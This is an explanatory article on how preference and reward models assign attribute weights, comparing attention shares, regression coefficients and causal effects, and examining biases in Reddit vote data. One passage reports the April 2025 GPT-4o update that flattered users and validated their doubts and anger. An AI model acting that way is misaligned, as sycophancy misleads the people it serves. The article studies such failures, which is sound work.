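# Checking the Attribute Weights of Preference Models against Community Preference Data

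## Preference models, attributes and communities

A preference model is a machine-learning model that gives a text, usually a question and its answer, a single number. Developers train it on people's comparisons of texts, so that the texts people preferred tend to get higher numbers. When developers use a preference model to train a chatbot or another language model, they call it a reward model.

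A reward model can predict quite accurately which of two answers a judge will pick without giving any insight into why, as *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) points out. Some researchers therefore build preference models that also output a weight for each of several attributes. An attribute is any describable property that a text can have more or less of, such as length, formality or sarcasm. These weights can lead to claims about people. For example, *PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025), which models 45 communities on the discussion site Reddit, reports that the history forum r/AskHistorians values verbosity. This claim about a forum with more than a million subscribers rests on numbers inside a neural network, which raises the question of how to check it against the subscribers themselves.

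### Two answers to one question

Gilbert (2020), in *I run the world’s largest historical outreach project*, studied r/AskHistorians through interviews, observation and the full comment log of one popular thread. Anyone can ask a question about history, and anyone who knows the subject can answer, including a panel of users whose expertise the moderators have vetted. Answers must be original, in-depth and comprehensive, with sources provided on request. Jokes and anecdotes are forbidden, and moderators delete comments that break the rules. Readers vote the remaining comments up or down, which affects what other readers see.

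Suppose somebody asks why so many European towns pulled down their walls in the nineteenth century. One historian writes 900 words, citing four books and discussing artillery, traffic and the price of land. Another gives only the main reason, in 60 words. Both answers are correct, but the longer one gets more votes.

### How a model learns from pairs

To learn from a pair like this, a model needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace to a 1929 paper by Zermelo on playing strengths and to its later formalisation by Bradley and Terry in 1952. It gives the probability that people prefer text A to text B:

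P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(score A − score B), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a difference of 0 and a probability of one half. If the model scores the long answer about town walls at 2.0 and the short one at 0.8, the difference is 1.2. The sigmoid of 1.2 is about 0.77, so the model predicts that readers will prefer the long answer about 77% of the time.

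For each pair, the training program calculates a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice people made. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.26 if readers preferred the long answer and 1.46 if they preferred the short one. The program then adjusts the network's parameters slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over thousands of pairs. The model learns whatever features of the text help to predict the choices, without being given length or sources as attributes.

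The formula uses only the difference between the two answers' scores, so adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the result. A score of 2.0 on the question about town walls therefore can't be compared with a score of 2.0 on a question about the Black Death. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, recommends judging a reward model by its predictions on comparisons held back from training, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to. The book also warns against treating the raw score as an absolute measure of worth.

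*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) explains that many different scoring functions fit the same comparisons, so an irrelevant feature can be indistinguishable from a relevant one. If the long answers on r/AskHistorians are nearly always the ones with sources, a model that scores length and a model that scores sources will predict the votes about equally well, and a developer can't tell from good predictions which of the two they have.

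The formula also assumes that one ranking underlies all the choices. A crowd might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, even when each member's own preferences are consistent. Fang and colleagues note that no set of scores can reproduce such a cycle.

### What the scores are for

Reward models are best known for their use in reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, they have the language model write many answers, score each one with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Reward models are also used to filter training data, to search automatically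 for inputs that make a model misbehave, and for best-of-N sampling, where a system generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, *One Bias After Another*, 2026).

All of these uses select for whatever raises the score. If agreeableness raises it, the language model becomes more agreeable, whether or not anybody wanted that. Something close to this happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with other changes. The company believes that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the clicks probably made things worse because users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. The new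 version flattered people and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after release. Offline evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had generally looked good, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on release tracked sycophancy specifically.

A developer also can't assume that reward models are much alike. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten openly available reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as a reply to the question of what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. Two models from the same developer ranked different words first, "love" for one and "freedom" for the other. The models also gave systematically low scores to words for some minority groups, an unintended result that may be a side effect of training against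 harmful content.

People also differ in which attributes they value, so a claim about what people value needs to specify the group. Movva and colleagues compared seven preference datasets and found that Reddit users favoured informal language and jokes, while the paid or recruited annotators behind two of the other datasets disfavoured them. Even within Reddit, r/AskHistorians bans jokes.

### What "valuing verbosity" could mean

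A model's reliance on an attribute is the amount a score would change if only that attribute changed. For example, if someone padded the short answer about town walls to 900 words without adding a single fact, any change in its score would reflect the model's reliance on verbosity. This is the most demanding sense in which a model could "value" verbosity. A looser sense is that long answers tend to get high scores, for whatever reason. A model that scored answers only on their citations would value verbosity in the looser sense on this forum, because cited answers tend to be long, but padding an answer would not change its score.

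The same distinction applies to human readers. Readers of r/AskHistorians might like length itself, in which case padding would earn votes, or they might want thorough, sourced answers, which tend to be long. The rules that Gilbert lists suggest the second, since they call for depth and comprehensiveness and set no word count. But moderators write those rules, and the readers who vote may well reward things the rules don't mention.

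The same votes could lead one developer to conclude that historians' readers like long text and build a system that pads its writing, and another to conclude that they like evidence and build a system that cites sources.

### Correlation and logistic regression

Most attempts to check a model against a community use one of two statistical tools. The simpler is the correlation coefficient, r, which measures how closely the plotted values of two quantities follow a straight line. It runs from −1 to 1. At 1 the points lie exactly on a rising line, at −1 they lie exactly on a falling line, and at 0 there is no straight-line trend. For r/AskHistorians, one could compute r between word count and votes across all answers.

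Squaring r gives the share of variance, the fraction of the variation in one quantity that a linear fit on the other accounts for. If r between length and votes were 0.5, length would account for 25 per cent of the variation in votes, and if r were 0.1, it would account for 1 per cent. Neither figure would show that length caused any votes.

Logistic regression models outcomes with two possible values, such as whether readers preferred answer A to answer B. It multiplies each measured quantity by a coefficient, adds up the results, and passes the sum through the sigmoid to get a probability. Fitting the regression means finding the coefficients that make the observed choices most probable. If the coefficient on length were 0.4 per hundred extra words and nothing else mattered, an answer 100 words longer than the other would win about 60 per cent of the time, and one 300 words longer about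 77 per cent.

The Bradley–Terry model is a form of logistic regression that takes the difference in scores as its input. Training a reward model amounts to fitting that regression with a neural network supplying the scores.

Regression has a large advantage over plain correlation because it can estimate the effect of each of several quantities while holding the others fixed. For example, Movva and colleagues relate people's choices to one feature at a time, such as whether an answer contains a joke, and include the difference in word count as a second input so that the coefficient on joking doesn't merely reflect that jokes are short. But a regression can only hold fixed the quantities that have been measured, and Movva and colleagues caution that their features correlate with people's choices and may not cause them.

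### How length became the standard worry

Researchers who used RLHF on language models noticed from 2020 onwards that the outputs got longer. They mostly attributed this to PPO, the algorithm that adjusted the language model. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) traced most of the increase to the reward models instead.

They used three preference datasets. In WebGPT, human annotators compared long answers to open-ended questions. In the Stack dataset, the preferred answer was the one with more upvotes on the Stack Exchange technical forums, so this dataset is the closest of the three to a community's own votes. In RLCD, a program generated both the dialogues and the preferences. For each dataset, they trained a reward model and ran RLHF with it. They then ran RLHF again with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length.

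| Dataset | How often the preferred text was the longer one | Correlation of reward with length | Win rate after ordinary RLHF | Win rate after length-only RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 63% | 64% |

The win rates compare each trained model with the same language model before RLHF, as judged by other language models instead of humans. Training with a reward based only on length did about as well as training with one learned from preferences. A bias toward long answers in the judges might explain some of this, but probably not all. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight outputs gave longer text than the length-only training did, but won only 48 per cent of the time.

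The first two columns of figures matter most for interpreting a model's weights. WebGPT's annotators preferred the longer answer 55.7 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than chance. This is a correlation of about 0.11 if "longer" and "preferred" are coded as plus or minus one. For the reward model trained on their choices, the correlation between score and length was 0.72, so length accounted for roughly half the variance in scores. The comparison is rough, because noise in individual choices lowers the human figure and because Singhal and colleagues measured the 0.72 on outputs generated by a language model. Still, the gap is wide, and it suggests that a model can give an attribute much more weight than the people whose choices it was trained on. The training records are consistent with this: when a reward model was confidently wrong about a pair, it had almost always scored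 the longer text higher.

Rebalancing the data so that longer texts no longer won more often removed the correlation with length on WebGPT, but the reward model's accuracy dropped from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, barely better than guessing. On Stack the correlation also disappeared and accuracy fell from 70 to 61.9 per cent, so that model's predictions evidently depended on more than length. On RLCD the correlation hardly changed.

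Since then, length has been the bias researchers usually suspect in reward models, although Fein and colleagues find that several newer models penalise verbose answers. Singhal and colleagues acknowledged that rewarding length may be legitimate, since a longer answer can be more informative. Their Stack data recorded which answers got more upvotes, but not what the voters liked about them.

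## What an attribute weight is

The claim that r/AskHistorians values verbosity is based on an attention share, one of four numbers that researchers report as an attribute's weight. For the same attribute in the same model, the four can lead to different conclusions, even about whether the attribute raises or lowers the score.

| Kind of weight | What it measures | Sign | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
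| Attention share | How much of one attribute's internal representation the model mixes in when it combines several | None (always between 0 and 1) | None |
| Regression coefficient | How much scores differ, on average, between texts that differ in the attribute but match on the other measured attributes | Positive or negative | Score points per unit of the attribute |
| Coefficient on a labelled component | The number by which the model multiplies a sub-score, such as "helpfulness", before adding up the total | Depends on the design | Score points per point of the sub-score |
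| Causal effect | How much the score changes when somebody changes only that attribute | Positive or negative | Score points per change made |

The causal effect is how much the model relies on the attribute. People usually have this in mind when they hear that a model "values" something.

Several different numbers can correctly describe the relationship between length and a model's score. For example, a made-up model rates each history answer for sourcing and for length (in hundreds of words), and computes its score as 0.5 × sourcing − 0.1 × length, so the coefficient on length is −0.1. On the forum, however, an answer with 100 extra words typically has a sourcing rating half a point higher, so its score is 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.15 higher. A regression of scores on length alone would give +0.15, while one that included the sourcing rating would give −0.1. If someone pads an answer with 100 empty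 words, and the sourcing rating rises by 0.3 because padded text looks a bit more scholarly, the score rises by 0.15 − 0.1 = 0.05, which is the causal effect of the padding.

### How PrefPalette computes its shares

Li and colleagues chose 19 attributes for PrefPalette. Nine concern style and manners: formality, verbosity, directness, assertiveness, supportiveness, politeness, sarcasm, humour and empathy. The other ten are the basic human values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including security, power, tradition, achievement and stimulation.

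Reddit comments aren't labeled for any of these attributes, so the researchers generated labeled versions. They took 100 comments from each of 680 subreddits and had Llama 3 405B, a large language model from Meta, rewrite every comment at five levels of an attribute. The rewrites were supposed to keep the meaning and all the other attributes the same, which is hard to do. In the one full example that Li and colleagues print, which varies supportiveness, the length also varies, from 18 words in the neutral version to 57 in the most hostile and 49 in the most supportive.

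The five versions of each comment form ten pairs, for a total of 680,000 pairs per attribute. For each attribute, Li and colleagues trained a small model with the Bradley–Terry formula to give the higher-level version the higher score. These attribute predictors ranked between 98.4% and 100% of new synthetic pairs correctly. This is good evidence that the predictors learned what the large model treats as sarcasm or security, but weaker evidence about what Reddit users would call sarcastic. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't validate the learned attributes directly with human annotations.

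The preference model then reads a post and a comment and forms an internal representation of them, a long list of numbers written here as h. Each attribute predictor also reads the comment and supplies its own list, h₁ to h₁₉. A small network computes a relevance number e for each attribute and turns the 19 numbers into shares:

eᵢ = w₃ · tanh(W₁hᵢ + W₂h + b₁) + b₂

shareᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / (exp(e₁) + … + exp(e₁₉))

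The w, W and b terms are parameters the model learns in training, and tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The second line is the softmax function, which makes every share positive and makes the shares add up to 1. With only three attributes and relevance numbers of 2, 1 and 0, the shares would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Because the total is fixed, one attribute's share can only rise if others fall.

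Finally, the model adds up the attribute representations in proportion to their shares, scales the result by a learned number γ (which starts at 0.5), adds it to h, and converts the sum to a score with one more list of learned numbers, w. Written out, this is:

score = w·h + γ × (share₁ × w·h₁ + … + share₁₉ × w·h₁₉) + constant

To get a community's profile, Li and colleagues average each attribute's share over all the examples from that community. Some of the results are:

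| Community | Highest shares | Lowest shares |
|---|---|---|
| r/AskHistorians | Verbosity, stimulation | Security, power |
| r/MaliciousCompliance | Sarcasm, directness | Assertiveness, power |
| r/RoastMe | Directness, sarcasm | Achievement, security |
| r/femalefashionadvice | Hedonism, tradition | Sarcasm, power |
| r/2meirl4meirl | Tradition, humour | Formality, assertiveness |
| r/dataisbeautiful | Stimulation, empathy | Security, achievement |

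Several of these pairs are unsurprising. People go to r/RoastMe to have strangers insult them, so directness and sarcasm make sense there. It's harder to see why tradition would come first in r/2meirl4meirl, which is for bleak, self-deprecating memes, or why empathy would come second in a forum for charts. With 19 attributes, some of the top pairs would probably look sensible by chance.

The profiles may also be flatter than they look from the rankings. Li and colleagues list the most influential attributes, with scores, beside some example comments. For r/humor these are stimulation (7.80), empathy (7.67) and humour (7.48). Two r/humor examples have the same three scores, so the scores are presumably averages for the community. Li and colleagues don't state whether the scores are percentages of attention. If they are, an even split would give every attribute 5.3, and humour is only modestly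 above that in a forum devoted to it. The profile for r/blackmirror, a forum about the television series, is more lopsided, with stimulation at 17.51. Li and colleagues credit a correct prediction in r/confession to the model's emphasis on empathy and supportiveness, but the three attributes they list are stimulation, directness and hedonism.

### How much the attributes help

Across the 45 communities, PrefPalette picks the comment with more net votes in 84.9% of pairs, where guessing would get 50%. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that Li and colleagues prompted for a judgement, gets 57.9%. They describe the difference of 27 percentage points as a 46.6% improvement, measured relative to GPT-4o's score.

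Most of the gap comes from sources other than the attributes. A one-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes gets 80.9%. Adding the comments' posting times raises this to 83.7%. The 19 attributes add another 1.2 points on average, though they add 4.1 points in r/humor, from 87.3 to 91.4%.

The nine style attributes alone give 84.5%, and the ten values alone give 84.4%. Each set achieves more than half of the gain, so the two must contain some of the same information. This makes the shares harder to interpret as importance, because if two attributes can substitute for each other, the model can divide attention between them in many ways and predict the votes about equally well.

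When Li and colleagues gave the preference model each attribute's score as plain text, instead of the predictors' internal representations, accuracy was 84.0%, only 0.3 points above the model without attributes. They conclude that the representations help more because the model can weight them flexibly. Another possible explanation is that the representations contain useful information besides the attribute they are named after. Each one comes from a language model that has read the whole comment, and nothing in the training forces the "sarcasm" representation to contain only information about sarcasm.

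### What a high share can mean

Attribute i contributes γ × shareᵢ × w·hᵢ to the score. Whether it raises or lowers the score depends on w·hᵢ, which the community profiles do not include.

Suppose verbosity has a share of 0.67 for both answers about the town walls, and γ is 0.5. If w·hᵢ is 1 for the long answer and −1 for the short one, verbosity favours the long answer by 0.67 points. If the values are swapped, it favours the short answer by the same amount. If w·hᵢ is 1 for both, verbosity adds the same amount to each score and doesn't affect which answer wins. Verbosity can therefore have the same share in a model that favours long answers, one that favours short answers and one that ignores length. It could even top the PrefPalette profile of a forum whose members hate long answers.

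A low share is no safer to interpret than a high one, because the model can reward an attribute without giving it much attention weight. The model's main representation h comes from the full text of the comment, so the model can detect length or sarcasm there and reward it through the w·h term, whatever the attention network does.

The training procedure encourages this. Running 19 extra predictors takes a lot of computation, and Li and colleagues wanted a model that could work without them, so they randomly switched off the attribute input during training. The probability of switching it off rises steadily to 80% three-fifths of the way through training, then stays there. This is meant to make the model store what it learned from the attributes in h. When somebody runs the finished model without the predictors, the attention shares do not affect the score.

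### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers were arguing about this long before PrefPalette. Neural networks often use attention to combine the representations of the words in a text, and by the late 2010s many papers displayed each word's share of the attention as a heatmap to show which words had led to a prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether this use of attention was justified. Most of their results come from recurrent networks, which read a text in order and mix information from neighbouring words into each word's representation. Their main results use the same kind of attention formula as PrefPalette.

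They first compared each word's share of attention with two other measures of its importance: how sensitive the output was to the word (its gradient) and how much the output changed when they deleted it. If attention shows what mattered, the rankings should agree. The average rank correlation between attention and gradients, where 1 would be perfect agreement, was about 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on a task of telling hockey posts from baseball posts.

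They then shuffled the shares among the words, which often barely changed the prediction. They also searched for shares as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01, and often found some that were almost completely different. For one negative review, the original shares emphasised the word "waste". A different set emphasised "was", and the prediction was just as strongly negative. The main exception was a task of detecting diabetes in hospital records, where a few words are enough to identify the disease and moving attention away from them did change the prediction.

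Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to how Jain and Wallace had altered the shares. A trained network computes its shares with parameters learned together with the rest of the network, whereas Jain and Wallace detached the shares and chose new ones separately for every text. It isn't surprising that their search succeeded, because a typical film review in the data has 179 words, which gave them 179 numbers to adjust and only one output to preserve.

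Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own:

- **Equal shares.** They trained the model with every word's share fixed at the same value. On two news tasks this cost less than one point of F1, a measure of accuracy, so the learned shares were hardly needed. As they put it, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On the diabetes task it cost about 7 points.
- **Different random seeds.** They retrained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much the shares vary by chance. For short film-review sentences they were stable. For patients without diabetes they varied a lot, which makes the altered shares that Jain and Wallace found there less striking.
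- **Shares as a guide.** They gave the learned shares to a simpler model that looks at each word in isolation. On diabetes, this model scored 0.75 with the learned shares and 0.40 with equal ones, so the shares held real information about which words matter.
- **A trained adversary.** They trained a whole second model to make the same predictions with different shares. It succeeded, although its shares were less extreme than the ones Jain and Wallace had found. On three of four tasks, they were also much worse as a guide for the simpler model.

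The two papers agree on more than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, from a faithful one, which describes how the model reached its output. They defend attention as a source of plausible explanations but warn researchers against treating it as the only faithful one. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that anyone who wants faithful importance scores for words should use methods designed to produce them, and *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, expects the debate to continue for some time.

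PrefPalette's attention weights can support claims about what a community values only if they faithfully reflect what drives the model. The model divides its attention among 19 attributes instead of hundreds of words, which leaves fewer ways to rearrange the shares. But Jain and Wallace suspected that attention was unfaithful because each word's representation had absorbed information from the other words. When they used a simpler network without this mixing, the correlation between attention and gradients on film reviews rose to about 0.65. PrefPalette's attribute representations are also mixed, since each draws on the entire comment.

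The equal-shares test would be easy to apply here by fixing all 19 shares at 1/19, retraining, and seeing whether accuracy falls below 84.9%. Li and colleagues don't report doing this. They trained with three random seeds but give the spread only for accuracy, so a reader can't tell whether verbosity would still rank first in r/AskHistorians after retraining. They also compared a few of the shares with human ratings and votes, which checks those shares against the community but can't show how the model uses an attribute.

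### Labelled components

Some reward models give every attribute a visible sub-score instead of using attention over hidden representations. The best known is ArmoRM, from *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024). It has 19 sub-scores (the match with PrefPalette's 19 attributes is a coincidence). Each one predicts a rating, such as helpfulness, honesty, safety or code readability, from one of several public datasets. A second network, called the gating network, reads the user's question and outputs 19 non-negative weights that sum to 1. Safety should get a large weight for a question that might draw a dangerous answer and a small weight for a maths question.

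Wang and colleagues found that most of the sub-scores rose with verbosity, so a sum with only positive weights would have favoured long answers. They therefore subtracted a multiple λᵢ of the verbosity sub-score from each of the others, choosing λᵢ so that the remainder had no rank correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. If gᵢ is the gating weight and rᵢ the sub-score, the total is:

score = Σ gᵢ × (rᵢ − λᵢ × r_verbosity)

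Collecting the terms shows that the final coefficient on verbosity is its own gating weight minus the sum of all the gᵢλᵢ, and this coefficient can be negative. *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model (ArmoRM)*, the released model's documentation by Wang, Xiong and colleagues, gives the example of a user asking for synonyms of "beautiful", where the coefficient is −0.109. A longer answer would tend to raise the other sub-scores too, and the negative coefficient is meant to cancel that out, so it doesn't mean that ArmoRM scores long answers to this question lower overall. The coefficient is sizeable because the designers wanted the overall relationship with length to be close to zero.

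The largest coefficient in the same example is 0.199, on a sub-score called "code-complexity", although the question has nothing to do with code. Wang and colleagues ignored missing ratings in training, so this sub-score was trained only on ratings of programming answers, and its value for a list of synonyms is an extrapolation. The gating network was trained on people's overall preferences and will use any sub-score that helps to predict them, whatever its label. "Code-complexity" may happen to track something useful about lists of words, but the name doesn't help anyone work out what.

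RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, uses only ArmoRM's total score, so ArmoRM's high result there doesn't show that its sub-scores are labelled accurately. An audit of the labels has to test each sub-score separately, and its results depend heavily on the test data. In ordinary preference data, the better answer is often clearer, more correct and longer, so a sub-score that measures general quality could predict people's choices well under almost any label. A sub-score that measures verbosity perfectly could still predict those choices badly, because people weren't choosing on verbosity. To check whether a label is accurate, an auditor needs pairs of answers that human raters scored differently on the labelled quality and about the same on everything else.

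A coefficient isn't a causal effect, even if its label is accurate. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) ran a related test on the network layers, rather than the attributes, of ArmoRM and Skywork, another open reward model. In both models, the layers' contributions add up exactly to the final score. The test replaced each layer's activity on the preferred answer with its activity on the rejected one and measured the change in score. The average rank correlation between a layer's contribution and this causal effect was −0.027 for ArmoRM and −0.256 for Skywork. In Skywork, the last layers contributed the most, but replacing their activity often changed the score little. The first layers had the largest effects despite contributing little directly, because all later layers depend on them. Each correlation comes from a single pair of texts, and there were only three pairs per model, so the exact values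 mean little, but the gap between contribution and effect was large in all six cases.

Nadaf also got conflicting results from two measurements of verbosity in Skywork. Adding the model's internal "verbosity" direction to its activity raised the score, but in three test pairs the longer text scored lower. Three pairs are far too few to establish a length penalty. The result from the internal direction is also doubtful, because the directions for "confidence" and "hedging" both raised the score too, even though they are close to opposites.

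### Regressing the scores on features

A regression needs no access to a model's internals. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) applied regression to two reward models from the OpenAssistant project, before and after training on 160,800 pairs of dialogues that Anthropic had collected to make models helpful and harmless. GPT-4 Turbo labeled every dialogue for the presence or absence of 19 features. Helpfulness and harmlessness were the intended, or "target", features. The other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, were "spoiler" features that a model might learn to reward by accident.

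They then regressed the reward score on all the features together, with a separate baseline for each prompt. After training on the dataset, the coefficient on harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, so a harmless text went from scoring lower than an otherwise similar harmful one to scoring about two points higher. The coefficient on eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Unlike attention shares, these coefficients can be positive or negative, and they are measured in points of the reward score.

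As in any regression, though, each coefficient controls only for the other features on the list. Some features nearly always occur together, so Revel and colleagues dropped any feature when the others could predict more than 80% of its variance. This stabilises the remaining coefficients, but they can then include the effects of the dropped features. The labels are also uncertain, as some changed when a different language model assigned them.

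The coefficients describe the reward model's preferences, which may differ from people's. In 26% of pairs, the trained model still preferred the answer that the human annotator had rejected. To learn what the annotators rewarded, one would have to run the regression on their choices.

### Weights need a range

In decision analysis, "price matters more than location" means little without a specified range of prices and locations. A buyer who can reasonably ignore price when flats cost from £300,000 to £305,000 will choose mainly on price when they cost from £200,000 to £600,000, even though the buyer's attitude to money is the same.

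An attribute can have the same coefficient in two datasets but affect scores by very different amounts. Suppose two forums both reward length at 0.4 points per hundred words. If answers run from 50 to 100 words on one forum and from 100 to 1,500 on the other, length can change a score by at most 0.2 points on the first and 5.6 on the second. Whether a researcher finds a difference between the forums therefore depends on whether they report the coefficient or how much length can change a score.

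Revel and colleagues avoid the ambiguity because their features are either present or absent, so 2.09 is the difference between a harmful text and a harmless one. ArmoRM's designers, however, rescaled all ratings to run from 0 to 1, from source scales that included 0 to 4 and 1 to 10. A coefficient of 0.2 therefore amounts to 0.05 per original point on the first scale and about 0.022 on the second.

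Equal weights don't imply equal influence. In *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a reward model that scores accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage and fidelity to context from 1 to 5. They report that each score drops most when the quality it is named after is degraded, which is the kind of evidence needed to show that a score measures what its label says. The model takes the plain average of the five scores, so each attribute has a weight of one fifth. But if two answers differ by three points in accuracy and score the same on the other four attributes, accuracy alone decides their ranking.

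An attention share can't be converted in this way because it has no unit. Even a reader who knew verbosity's share in r/AskHistorians to three decimal places couldn't calculate from it how many points or votes another hundred words would be worth.

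## What votes and ratings from a community record

To check whether r/AskHistorians values verbosity, researchers can use Reddit votes as a record of what the forum's readers prefer. Registered users can vote each comment up or down once, and a comment's net votes are its upvotes minus its downvotes. But nobody asks readers to choose between two comments, so researchers have to construct the comparisons afterwards. Votes also depend on much more than the text.

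### Turning votes into pairs

In PrefPalette, Li and colleagues treat the comment with more net votes as the preferred one. However, an older comment has had longer to collect votes. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which contains 385,563 pairs from 18 subreddits, therefore includes a pair only if the later comment has the higher score. In *COMPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) used the same rule to build a dataset of more than a million pairs from 187 subreddits. They also required the preferred comment to have at least twice as many votes as the other, and kept at most five pairs per thread.

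For example, say the question about town walls gets an answer at 10:00 that ends up with 40 votes, one at 11:00 with 90 and one at 15:00 with 60. Kumar and colleagues would keep the pair of 10:00 and 11:00 answers, because the later answer overtook the earlier one. The 15:00 answer also overtook the 10:00 one, but they would drop that pair because 60 is only 1.5 times 40. They would also drop the pair of 11:00 and 15:00 answers, because the winner had a four-hour head start, which leaves one usable comparison from the three answers.

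Some filters remove the pairs that would be most useful for checking a particular attribute. Kumar and colleagues discard a pair if one comment has more than five times as many sentences as the other, which would probably exclude the 900-word and 60-word answers about town walls. SHP includes only comments with more upvotes than downvotes, so it leaves out comments that readers rejected outright.

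The time rule can also make readers seem to have a preference they don't have. Long answers probably take longer to write, so they tend to arrive later. In every pair the rule keeps, the later comment is the winner. Even if readers ignored length, the winners would tend to be longer than the losers, and a model trained on the pairs would learn to favour long comments. *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data* (2020) describes a method that instead pairs replies posted within an hour of each other and requires a minimum gap between their scores. This limits the earlier reply's head start without requiring the later one to be the winner.

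### Time and position on the page

Early comments get more votes than their extra time on the page can explain. *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation* (Ye, Grogan and colleagues, 2024) studied 3.16 million direct replies to posts in 11 subreddits about mental health. Ye and colleagues simulated voters who arrive at a steady rate and upvote a random comment from those already posted. Early comments did well in the simulation, but the first 30% of comments did even better in the real data. Ye and colleagues think the likely reason is that early comments reach the top of the page, where more readers see and upvote them. When two comments have equal scores, Reddit puts the earlier one first.

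*Consumers and Curators* (2017), a study of browsing on Reddit, found that users were about four times as likely to interact with the top post in a list as with the tenth. Reddit also shows only the top 200 comments in a thread by default, and popular threads can have thousands.

Ye and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate every comment on seven qualities, including relevance, empathy and practical advice. The correlation between a comment's average rating and its vote ranking within the thread was in the expected direction but only 0.08, so the ratings account for less than 1% of the variance in ranking. This suggests that correlations between attributes and Reddit votes can be tiny, even for qualities that people seeking help presumably care about. It doesn't show that votes are nearly random, because GPT-4 may be a poor judge of what these communities want.

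PrefPalette's results also indicate how much timing matters. Its version with posting times follows the vote predictor in *ValueScope* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2024), which reads the post's title and the time information along with the comment. This version beat the text-only model by 2.8 points on average, with a gain of 6 points in r/ProgrammerHumor but only 1.5 in r/AskHistorians. The average gain is more than twice what the 19 attributes added afterwards. When Li and colleagues trained on votes from 2022 and tested on January 2023, the text-only model scored 56.2% and the one with time information scored 68%.

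The gain of 2.8 points probably understates the effect of timing on votes, because a text-only model can learn some of that effect from the text. If the first comments in a thread are usually short jokes, and early comments get more votes, the model can learn to score short jokes highly. The weights on "short" and "humorous" would then partly reflect timing.

### Earlier votes

Readers can usually see a comment's score before they vote. A comment with a high score might get more upvotes because the score persuades readers or because the comment is good, and observing votes isn't enough to separate the two explanations. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, separated them with an experiment on a news site similar to Reddit. Over five months, they randomly gave 101,281 new comments an artificial upvote, an artificial downvote or no vote. Live Science's *Why Positive Online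 Ratings Hold Surprising Sway* reports that users viewed the comments more than 10 million times and rated them more than 308,000 times.

A single artificial upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to upvote a comment and raised final scores by 25% on average. An artificial downvote attracted more downvotes, but also enough corrective upvotes to cancel them out. MIT News reports that the herding appeared for politics, business, and culture and society, but not for economics, IT, general news or "fun". Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, writes that opinion change accounts for at least part of the effect, and that the team found little evidence that the artificial votes worked by attracting more generous voters instead.

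That site listed comments by date, so an upvote didn't move a comment up the page. On Reddit it can. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar experiment on Reddit itself, with 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments:

| One artificial vote | Effect on average final score |
|---|---|
| Upvote on a comment, news site | +25% |
| Downvote on a comment, news site | No significant effect |
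| Upvote on a comment, Reddit | No significant effect |
| Downvote on a comment, Reddit | −37.4% |
| Upvote on a post, Reddit | +11% |
| Downvote on a post, Reddit | −5% |

For comments, the two experiments disagree about which kind of vote matters. Glenski and Weninger suggest that one downvote can push a new comment out of the 200 that Reddit shows, so few people see it and nobody corrects the vote. The exact percentages also depend heavily on a handful of comments that get thousands of votes, while most get none. But both experiments found that one early vote can change a comment's final score, so 500 upvotes are not 500 independent judgements. SHP's documentation warns that preferences might differ if readers voted without seeing the scores.

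Herding matters more for checking attribute weights when the first voters' tastes differ from those of later readers. When their tastes are the same, it mostly adds noise. But if the first voters like quick jokes more than later readers do, for example, herding biases the final count toward quick jokes.

### What moderators remove

On r/AskHistorians, the votes cover only the comments that moderators leave up. Moderators remove jokes and unsupported answers under the forum's rules, which Gilbert describes. A one-line joke about town walls might have been popular, but most readers never get the chance to vote on it, so its absence from the data is not evidence that readers dislike jokes.

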